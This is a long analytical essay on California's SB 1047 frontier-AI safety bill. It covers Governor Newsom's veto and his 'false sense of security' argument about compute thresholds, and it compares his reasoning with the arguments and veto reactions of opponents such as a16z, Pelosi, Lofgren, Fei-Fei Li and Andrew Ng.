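# Why SB 1047's opponents welcomed Newsom's veto, and whether they shared his "false sense of security" argument

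## The bill, the veto and the "false sense of security" argument

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Technology companies, investors and several members of Congress had fought the bill, mostly arguing that it would burden innovation, and they welcomed the veto. Newsom's best-known reason was that the bill covered only the biggest models and so might give the public "a false sense of security". Whether the opponents shared that reasoning depends on exactly what it was, and the veto message contains several arguments, some of which are in tension with each other.

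### What the bill required, and of whom

SB 1047 put duties on anyone who developed a "covered model". Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Some accounts, such as Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*, wrongly give the two conditions as alternatives. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, training it further on additional data, became the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. No existing model had reached the main threshold at the time of the veto, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

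Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol, with a redacted copy for the public. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

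According to the bill's text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have led to a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

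Under another provision relevant to the veto, a state body called the Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027 so that they applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency could not have changed the cost thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. So however far it lowered the compute threshold, the bill would still not have covered a model that cost $20 million to train.

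The bill drew opposition from industry, Congress and academia. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the law would have regulated, opposed it, as did Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Another opponent was Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Meta, Amazon, Google and Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed the bill even though it came from a state senator of her own party and city. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom against it. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recounts that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, feared for open-source and academic research.

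### The proxy argument

In the message he sent back with the unsigned bill, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, presented the debate as a choice between two kinds of threshold. A law can pick out models by their cost and compute, or the state can evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". The passage about false security follows directly. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

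1. Cost and compute do not track how dangerous a model is.
2. Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.
3. The public would take the law as a sign that the state had the technology under control.
4. So the law could reassure people falsely.

The first premise is largely right, and even people who favour compute thresholds accept it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and accept that some models trained with little compute could be a significant danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute predicts a model's capabilities only roughly, and capabilities predict harm only roughly, so the errors compound. Developers can also raise capability without crossing a training threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists letting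 a model compute for longer when it answers, and distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

But compute can still be a decent first filter even though it measures risk poorly, and Heim and Koessler propose using it that way. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and cutting it to avoid the law usually makes the model worse. A test of dangerous capabilities is closer to the real concern, but it requires a built model. Heim and Koessler caution that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

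SB 1047 mostly fits that advice. The bill required developers to assess any model that crossed the threshold, and the result determined whether they could lawfully release it. Some duties, such as the shutdown capability and the yearly audit, applied automatically. But Newsom drew too sharp a contrast between compute and "actual risks", because the bill used compute to decide who had to evaluate actual risks. Any state that wants such evaluations needs some way to decide who must do them.

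Newsom worded the second premise carefully, writing that dangerous smaller models "may emerge". That was a forecast in September 2024, and the evidence for it has since grown. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, examined benchmark scores for more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size a model needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power an attacker would need to run disinformation botnets, spear-phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake campaigns with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-center chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign in the study.

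That is good evidence that small models can do harm, but weaker evidence for Newsom's claim that they may be "equally or even more dangerous" than the models under the bill. Puri's campaigns are frauds and deceptions, most of them far below mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size can carry them out successfully. If a small model in 2026 matches a big one from 2024, that may be a reason to lower the threshold over time, but it doesn't make the small model as dangerous as the big models of 2026. Newsom's premise is perhaps stronger for "specialised" models, since a narrow model built for biology, say, could be very risky for its size. Puri did not study that case.

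The third premise differs from the others because Newsom assumes it. He cites no survey and no earlier law that lulled the public, and he doesn't explain how this one would. For the premise to hold, people would have to know about the law, overestimate its reach, and relax as a result. Polls from the time don't show whether this would have happened. The Communications of the ACM column cites one in which 65 percent of Californians supported SB 1047, but people can support a law without thinking it sufficient.

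The premise also counts against laws that Newsom supported, because any law that covers part of a problem could reassure people about the rest of it. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) listed 17 AI bills that he had signed in the previous 30 days, on matters such as deepfakes, watermarks and the digital likenesses of actors, and called them "the most comprehensive legislative package in the nation". That phrase seems at least as likely to give Californians a false sense of security as a bill about models that cost more than $100 million.

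Even if we grant all three premises, they establish only one drawback of the bill, and Newsom does not weigh it against the protection the bill would have provided. A partial law might make the public too calm, but it would still provide some protection that the public lacks under the veto. He could have made the respectable argument that a bad law uses up the political will for a better one, but it isn't in his message.

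### The other objections

Newsom made at least four other complaints, which are easy to confuse with the proxy argument because some of them appear in the same sentences.

The first is about deployment. SB 1047 did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. This points towards use-based regulation, which sets rules for harmful or high-risk uses of AI instead of for developing models. The law firm Covington & Burling, in *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), saw a similarity to Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which passed in May 2024.

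Newsom also complained that the bill imposed "stringent standards" on "even the most basic functions" whenever a large model performed them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had supported the bill, disputed this line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. On his reading, the bill regulated no functions. Developers had to assess whether a model was safe to release, and after that a customer-service bot running on it faced no extra hurdle. This is nearly right, although the audits and annual reviews would have continued after release. The "stringent standards" applied to the model's developer, regardless of how many trivial things people then did with the model.

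Newsom also objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he wanted a framework that would keep pace with the technology. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body then writing guidance on national security risks. He did not mention that SB 1047 told developers to take that institute's guidance into account, or that it provided for yearly updates of the compute threshold. His complaint about adaptability has some force against the bill's cost figure, which was fixed.

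Newsom gives innovation, the opponents' main theme, half a sentence. At the end of the passage on smaller models, he adds that the bill's approach came "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good.

### Too narrow and too broad

Taken together, these objections were that the bill was both under-inclusive, because it left out small models dangerous enough to regulate, and over-inclusive, because it covered basic functions of large systems that were not dangerous enough. Reporters had trouble with the combination. Despite its title, JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* said in its first sentence that Newsom had found the bill "insufficiently broad".

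Wiener made the same point, but as a complaint. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, released by his office on the day of the veto, he summarized the governor's criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text.

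The double charge is logically sound, though, because one bad measure can produce both errors. Suppose a company spends $150 million and uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that proves harmless, while a laboratory spends $5 million on one that gives real help in making a pathogen. SB 1047 would have covered the first and missed the second. Lowering the threshold to cover the second would bring in many more harmless models, and raising it to exempt the first would also exempt a greater number of dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off. Only a better measure would reduce both errors at once, so Newsom was entitled to complain of both, provided he had such a measure to offer.

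Newsom wanted regulation to depend on how a model is deployed, but his veto message is inconsistent on this point. He treats danger as a property of the model when he worries about small models, but as a property of the use when he worries about basic functions. The same large model can answer questions about a phone bill and help plan a cyberattack, so we can't infer much from a harmless use about whether its developer should have tested it. A rule about uses makes sense for frauds and biased decisions, but it comes late for the catastrophes that SB 1047 listed, since the person planning one is unlikely to obey it. Mowshowitz makes this objection forcefully, and it seems right given the bill's purpose.

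The two charges also call for opposite changes to the bill. Covering small models would have meant regulating startups and universities, and the high threshold was meant partly to spare them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists sparing them among the main advantages of regulating by compute. Anyone who took the under-inclusion charge as a demand for a wider law would have had to accept much more of the burden that the innovation objection was about.

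### Two views Newsom rejected, and a remark at Dreamforce

Near the end of the message, Newsom disagreed with people who might have expected his support. "To those who say there's no problem here to solve", or that California has no role in regulating the national security side of AI, he wrote, "I disagree". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". The message committed him to trying again, and the same day he announced a group of experts, including Li, to help design the next attempt.

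Newsom had sounded different twelve days earlier, on 17 September, at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. He spoke there of the bill's possible "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation* adds that he worried in particular about the open-source community, asked which risks were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical", and praised the narrower bills he was signing on stage as "surgical".

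Newsom had already raised three of the veto message's objections at Dreamforce, at least in outline: innovation, evidence, and a preference for rules about particular uses. He did not make the proxy argument there, as far as these reports show, and Mowshowitz concludes that he made it up afterwards. Mowshowitz argues that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely, and that a governor who feared for small developers could hardly object in good faith that the bill left them alone. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second is less secure. A law aimed at large models can still frighten the small companies that build on those models when the weights are open, so Newsom may have held both concerns. The dates do suggest that he worried about innovation first and turned to the false security argument when he had to explain himself in writing.

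## What the opponents had argued before the veto

The opponents had spent months setting out their reasons in letters, op-eds and interviews before Newsom wrote his message. Fortune (2024) summarized their case in July. They objected that the bill was vague and regulated models instead of uses, and they feared it would make developers liable for what customers did, hurt startups and open source, and help China. None of these objections is the proxy argument, but several opponents also criticized the compute threshold. That criticism could mean either that the threshold covered models it shouldn't or that it missed models it should have covered.

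### Steel and cars

Among the opponents, a16z came closest to Newsom's first premise. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a Q&A the firm published in June, general partner Midha (2024) compared the operations used in training to the steel or electricity used to make a car. The quantity helps to tell a sedan from a truck, but it is a poor guide to what the car can do. Midha added that algorithms were improving and computing was getting cheaper, so models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would match a 10^26 model of 2024 "within a fairly short time frame".

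Up to this point, Midha's argument is the same one Newsom made three months later. But Midha concluded that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" and hurt startups, which doesn't follow. A model that matches today's largest with a tenth of the compute falls below the threshold and stays there, however capable it is. The conclusion would have followed under the bill's first version, which also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. By June, though, the bill had only two fixed conditions, compute and cost, and Midha went on to discuss them.

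Midha thought the cost condition was no better than the compute threshold, because nobody had settled whether it included data, salaries, earlier training runs or human feedback. The final text settled most of that by counting only the cost of computing power. But no definition would have satisfied Midha, who wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and laws aimed at malicious users. Even a perfect test of how dangerous a model is would still have led to some models being regulated, so his case against the bill depended little on his objection to compute as a measure.

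Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that fought the bill alongside a16z, made the measurement point more directly, writing that 10^26 operations might not capture the capabilities or risks of future models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that he could "understand this concern". He defended the threshold as a way to exclude models like those then on the market, which were all below it and which developers had tested and found unable to cause critical harm. The state could also change the threshold later. His defense is a decent answer to the concern that the bill covered too many models, but it doesn't help much with a small model that turns out to be dangerous in 2026, and he didn't claim that it did.

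### Where the threshold would have moved

On 2 August, a16z (2024) answered Wiener in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and predicted that they would soon cover many startups. His main evidence was a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year.

On compute alone, a16z was right that a developer well under the 10^26-operation threshold could soon be over it. A developer whose largest training run uses 3 × 10^25 operations would need about 3.33 times as much compute to reach the threshold. If its training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, this takes log(3.33)/log(4.1) ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

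Meanwhile, algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third and the price of computing falls by 30 percent. Suppose also that a 10^26 run costs exactly $100 million today.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growing developer's run (operations) | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
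| A run that matches today's 10^26 model (operations) | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Cost of a 10^26 run | $100 million | $70 million | $49 million |
| Compute that $100 million buys (operations) | 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |

The bill does end up covering the growing developer. But after a year, a model as capable as today's largest needs only a third of the threshold compute and costs about $23 million to train, so the bill doesn't cover it. Midha described this second effect, and it leads to Newsom's conclusion. Both effects can occur at once, since the largest training runs can exceed the threshold even as models that match the previous year's best fall below it.

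Falling prices also weaken the prediction about startups. A model had to meet both conditions, so the developer in the table isn't covered when it reaches 10^26 operations after ten months, because that run now costs about $74 million. It becomes covered after about fourteen months, when it is using 1.5 × 10^26. The letter cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and the export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" an ordinary smartphone would now exceed. As the letter describes them, those limits applied only to computing speed. SB 1047 also had a price condition, so it would not have covered a model trained with computing as cheap as a phone.

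a16z had an answer to this, which was that startups' budgets were rising too. The letter claimed that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. As evidence it offered that many of them, including several of its own investments, had raised well over that amount. But money raised is not money spent on computing for one training run, which is what the bill counted. Wiener had insisted that only large labs could meet the condition. He was probably closer to the truth in 2024, although a few very well-funded young companies might have crossed the line within a year or two, and a16z invests in companies of that kind.

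The letter also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, apparently to show that the bill already reached further than Wiener admitted. This was a mistake, because that threshold applied to fine-tuning somebody else's covered model, and the three (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) were not fine-tuned versions of covered models.

One group of opponents did notice in June that models could escape regulation as computing got cheaper. In a coalition letter hosted by the International Center for Law & Economics, people from mostly free-market think tanks complained that a company that trained a model above the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a comparable one six months later and avoid regulation altogether. At the prices assumed above, a training run that cost $110 million would cost about $92 million six months later, so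 the example holds for models near the threshold.

This is under-inclusion, and it is the closest the opponents came to Newsom's argument when they wrote about the threshold. But the signers called the result "nonsensical" because it was unfair to the first company. They didn't write that the second company's model might be dangerous, or that people might wrongly think they were protected from it. They asked the legislature to change the bill substantially or withdraw it, and their other complaints were about cost, liability and open source.

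### What the August amendments removed

Several of a16z's objections were out of date within weeks, because the legislature amended the bill in mid-August. The letter had attacked a rule requiring developers to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury, which a16z thought would frighten founders. Wiener had replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not count. The amendments largely ended this argument. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that they replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped the proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. a16z had called the division's power to redraw the thresholds "unchecked", and a narrower version of that power went to the Government Operations Agency.

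KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* adds that the amendments limited lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. The final text also addressed a complaint about fine-tuning. The version a16z read had a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no cost threshold, and the final text added one of $10 million. a16z had also found the standard of "reasonable assurance" against critical harm hopelessly vague. The final text instead required "reasonable care", which is more familiar in American law.

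The two sides still disagreed about liability. Wiener argued that victims could already sue the developer of any model under ordinary tort law, and that his bill added only a narrow power for the Attorney General. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely economic loss. That may be true for a business whose software fails, but it applies poorly to the harms in SB 1047, because the victims of a biological attack have no contract with the developer and their losses aren't purely economic.

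The amended bill kept the main compute and cost thresholds and the requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits. According to Brice, the AI company Anthropic, which had criticized an earlier version, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms. The trade group Chamber of Progress and a16z still opposed it.

### "Entirely theoretical"

In a joint letter, Chamber of Progress and seven other organizations asked Newsom to veto the bill. NetChoice (2024), another trade group that signed the letter, published it, and Chamber of Progress announced it on 28 August in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The signers granted that the bill's supporters had accepted amendments in good faith, but thought the amendments could not fix the bill's "fundamental problem: it regulates model development instead of misuse". They agreed with Midha on this point,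 and to some extent with the governor's later complaint that the bill ignored how people deploy a model.

They also had a technical objection to the cost threshold. The bill valued computing power at average cloud prices, and they argued that no such average exists in practice, because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. This is a fair criticism, at least for a model near the threshold. They worried that developers wouldn't know whether the law applied to them. A more exact price would have solved that problem, but the bill still wouldn't have covered a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train.

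The letter's other main claim, that the harms the bill addressed were "entirely theoretical", is hard to reconcile with Newsom's reasoning. The signers called them that because nobody had yet misused a large general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior director for technology policy, repeated the phrase in a message attached to *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto that two a16z partners also signed. But if catastrophe from the largest models is too speculative to regulate, catastrophe from smaller ones is at least as speculative, so a law that omits smaller models leaves out no risk worth regulating. Someone who holds this view can still think the bill useless, but can't consistently complain that it leaves the public exposed to small models.

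Supporters answered that a lack of past disasters is weak evidence about the next generation of models. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, warned of "severe risks" from those models and described the bill as the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Newsom feared that the bill would falsely reassure the public, but supporters who called it a bare minimum were not claiming that it would solve the problem.

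### The harms the bill left out

Li and the House Democrats accused the bill of covering too little, but their complaint differed from Newsom's. In a Fortune op-ed on 6 August, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that the bill failed to address harms "including bias and deepfakes" and set an "arbitrary threshold" instead. She objected to the kinds of harm it left out, while Newsom objected to the kinds of model it left out. Lowering the compute threshold would have done nothing about bias, and a law against deepfakes would not have covered a small model that helps someone make a pathogen.

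Li feared that the bill's threshold would cover too much. Academic models fell below it in 2024, she noted, but universities would come under the law too if governments put more money into public research. She also misdescribed the threshold, writing that it covered models that used a certain amount of compute "or" cost $100 million, when the bill required both.

Most of the op-ed is about developers. Li argued that they cannot foresee every misuse of a model and that the bill would punish them for misuse they could not have foreseen. She thought the shutdown requirement, which she and other critics called a "kill switch", would "devastate" open source, because developers would not want to build on a program that someone else might turn off. She also expected it to hurt students who study openly available models.

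Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, responded to these claims in an open letter to Li. He wrote that the bill didn't ask developers to predict every use, only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of catastrophes. As he understood the latest version, the shutdown duty ended once an open model had left its developer's control. He also wrote that companies that can spend $100 million on a training run are "not exactly 'little-tech'". Marcus had the stronger argument on the first and third points. The shutdown duty was more contested. Wiener also wrote that it covered only models in the developer's possession, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear, but a16z read the same provision as exempting only modified copies.

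Li had a business interest in the matter. On 17 July, three weeks before her op-ed, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that a16z had invested in her company, World Labs. On 13 September, Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024) reported the company's confirmation that a16z was one of three joint lead investors. The op-ed did not mention World Labs or a16z.

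This doesn't refute anything she wrote, and her concern for universities fits her long career at Stanford. But readers who took her for an independent academic voice needed to know that the bill's most prominent investor opponent was funding her company. World Labs also illustrates a16z's point about budgets. With $230 million, it could in principle pay for a covered model, but the computing for a single training run would take nearly half of its money.

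The day after Li's op-ed, Zoe Lofgren made a similar case in more detail. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she called the bill "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks and said it largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She added that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the standards developers would have to follow did not yet exist. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, made the same case to Newsom on 15 August. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they thought the bill posed unnecessary risks to the state's economy and had "very little public safety benefit".

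In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that a single bill in Sacramento rarely tries to solve a whole problem. He listed nine other bills then before the legislature, on deepfakes, election deception, automated decisions and similar matters, and said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some of those. This seems a sufficient answer to the charge of neglect. On the hypothetical risks, he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He added that the bill deliberately focused on the largest models because they had the greatest potential for harm. Lofgren had not questioned this claim, which Newsom attacked seven weeks later.

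Nancy Pelosi was a prominent opponent but added little argument. Her statement of 16 August, *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that she wanted California to lead in protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought the bill "more harmful than helpful" to that end. *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi's reply for the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice, notes that she was repeating many of the House members' points. She did not discuss whether a model's compute indicates how dangerous it is. Brice mentions a possible rivalry, since Wiener was interested in Pelosi's House seat and might have faced her daughter Christine for it.

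Lofgren came nearer to Newsom's position after the amendments. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) urged the speaker of the State Assembly to stop the bill, and objected to the supporters' assurance that only a few major firms would have to comply. They warned that those firms could then bend the rules in their favor, and wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to "safely comply with the same requirements as large firms". Taken literally, this is a call for wider coverage, which no other opponent here made, but their reason was competition. They also argued that the bill would barely hinder anyone trying to build a weapon, because developers in other states could still release open models that Californians would download. They therefore thought the law would give little security, but they never suggested that it would mislead the public into feeling safe.

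## What the opponents said when they welcomed the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, and Pelosi thanked him less than an hour later. Companies, investors, politicians and business groups did the same over the next few days, mostly in statements of a few sentences. Many praised him for protecting innovation, and some repeated his complaints about evidence or deployment. In the statements on record, none of the leading opponents wrote that smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or that the law would have given the public a false sense of security. Three less prominent people came closer to saying that smaller models might be as dangerous. The computer scientist Andrew Ng came close to saying that the law would have falsely reassured the public, but for a reason that Newsom had rejected.

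### Who gave which reason

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* and The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* printed emailed statements from the large AI companies, and VentureBeat collected reactions from executives and academics. Several business groups published their own statements, including CalChamber (the state's chamber of commerce), the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), and the L.A. Area Chamber (2024). The table sorts the main statements by which of Newsom's objections each one repeats.

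| Speaker | Reason given | Newsom's objection it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, a16z | Growth and "freedom to compute" | Innovation |
| Nancy Pelosi | Opportunity for small entrepreneurs and academia | Innovation |
| Meta | The bill would have hurt innovation, jobs and open source | Innovation |
| Google | California continues to lead in responsible AI | Innovation, loosely |
| OpenAI | California stays a leader in AI innovation | Innovation |
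| Jennifer Barrera, California Chamber of Commerce | The bill would have stifled innovation | Innovation |
| Ahmad Thomas, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | "Chilling effect" and unnecessary burdens | Innovation |
| Zoe Lofgren | Rules need empirical data, and Congress should make them | Evidence |
| Fei-Fei Li | Governing AI depends on scientific evidence (no mention of the veto) | Evidence |
| Andrew Ng | The bill rested on speculative risks and regulated technology, not applications | Evidence, deployment |
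| Maria Salinas, Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce | The bill ignored "high-risk applications" and would have been costly | Deployment, innovation |
| Mike Capone, Qlik | Small models sometimes make critical decisions | Deployment, part of the proxy argument |
| Dean Ball, Mercatus Center | Size thresholds are going out of date | Part of the proxy argument |
| Ashwinee Panda, AI researcher | Small models will gain harmful capabilities | Part of the proxy argument |
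| Yann LeCun, Meta | The veto was "sensible" | None |

Chamber of Progress is missing from the table because it appears to have made no statement on the veto. The group had wanted Newsom to veto the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) mentions an AI-generated rock song that the group released, with the line "veto the chains that hold us down". A day later the Los Angeles Times quoted the group's Todd O'Boyle, who didn't think Newsom was "too close to the tech community" and said the governor was mindful of how much California's economy and budget owe to the industry. In the quoted remarks, O'Boyle did not comment on the reasons for the veto. The group's August letter can't show what it thought of Newsom's veto message, because he had not yet written it.

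The reports on the veto in Axios, The Verge, VentureBeat and Roll Call also don't quote Martin Casado, an a16z partner whom Ng credited with organizing "significant community efforts" against the bill. The only a16z partner they quote is Andreessen.

### Growth, startups and open source

Newsom's message gave innovation half a sentence, less than any other reason, yet it was by far the most common reason opponents gave for thanking him. SVLG's statement used the phrase "chilling effect", which Newsom had used at Dreamforce but left out of the message. Jim Wunderman, who leads the Bay Area Council, a business coalition that had signed the August letter, also cited innovation to explain Newsom's decision. Newsom was "trying to push AI forward in California", he said in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), and the bill "would have put the brakes on it".

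Some of the opponents' other reasons do not appear in Newsom's veto message. Meta and Ng said the veto had protected open source, a subject that Newsom had raised at Dreamforce but did not mention in writing. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could do all the proper safety tests and still be liable when somebody else modified its model and caused harm. Lav Varshney, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, wanted original developers and those who fine-tune their models to share responsibility. The bill's final text partly did this, but it shifted responsibility only to companies that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Opponents had already made these arguments over the summer, and anyone who held them had reason to welcome the veto whatever Newsom wrote.

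Andreessen's post is the hardest to reconcile with the veto message, because he welcomed the result for reasons of his own. Roll Call reported that he thanked the governor for choosing growth and "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". "Safetyism" and "doomerism" are disparaging names for putting safety first and for expecting AI to end in catastrophe. But Newsom had written that safety protocols "must be adopted" and had disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. "Freedom to compute" also conflicts with the proxy argument, which is that a compute threshold leaves too many models unregulated.

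Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had cautiously supported the bill, did take up Newsom's call for safety protocols. Clark thought the industry could thrive only if developers had to write meaningful safety policies for their most powerful systems and there was some way to check that they followed them. He called it "welcome news" that the governor shared this view. Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement, considered it diplomacy.

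Pelosi's thanks conflict with the veto message in a different way. She praised Newsom for recognizing a shared responsibility "to enable small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that Newsom had treated the exemption for small models as a defect, although its purpose was to spare small companies. Pelosi could reply that small firms and universities build on large models, but that would not support Newsom's complaint that the bill exempted small models. Big tech companies also seemed not to see the veto as a loss, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all welcomed it. Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that supported regulation, called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

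The business groups used similar vocabulary, but their positions differed. SBE Council's *California Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), a statement from a national small-business lobby, blamed the bill on "myopic fear". CalChamber called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and offered to help the state ensure "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models". Its position was close to Newsom's, except that it wanted state rules to conform to national standards, while he thought a California-only approach might be warranted. SVLG declared itself "fully aligned with the aims of the proposal". A month earlier it had signed the letter that called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", so at least one of these statements probably reflected the occasion more than SVLG's actual view.

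OpenAI told Axios that it hoped to work with California's legislators on "well-defined areas of public interest", such as deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy. Its examples did not include catastrophic risk, the subject on which Newsom had just promised to try again. This fits OpenAI's earlier view that the federal government should regulate AI.

### Evidence and uses

Of the opponents' statements, Lofgren's most clearly matches the veto message. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose", and Newsom had written that a California approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". As she noted, her letters had made this point all summer, and Newsom may have taken it from her side. The House Democrats' August letter had described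 methods for managing AI risk as "still in their infancy" and contrasted hypothetical risks with "demonstrable" ones. Both expressions appear in the veto message, but they are common enough that this is only a hint.

Lofgren differed from Newsom on who should act. She wanted the federal government to handle the issue and said that Congress and the administration were both moving on it, while Newsom allowed for the possibility that Congress would not act.

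Ng, who co-founded Coursera and the research team Google Brain, wrote the longest response among the well-known opponents. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) quoted two passages about evidence from the veto message, Newsom's complaint that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" and his praise for federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety". Ng took both as support for rules based on "science, not science-fiction", and dismissed much of what people call AI safety as speculation.

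This is a selective reading. The federal work mentioned in the second quotation was the US AI Safety Institute's guidance, which SB 1047 told developers to take into account. Ng also left out the sentences just before the first quotation, in which Newsom called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". Newsom wanted better evidence about catastrophic risks so that the state could regulate them, while Ng thought such bills served people who used "science fiction narratives" to advance their agendas.

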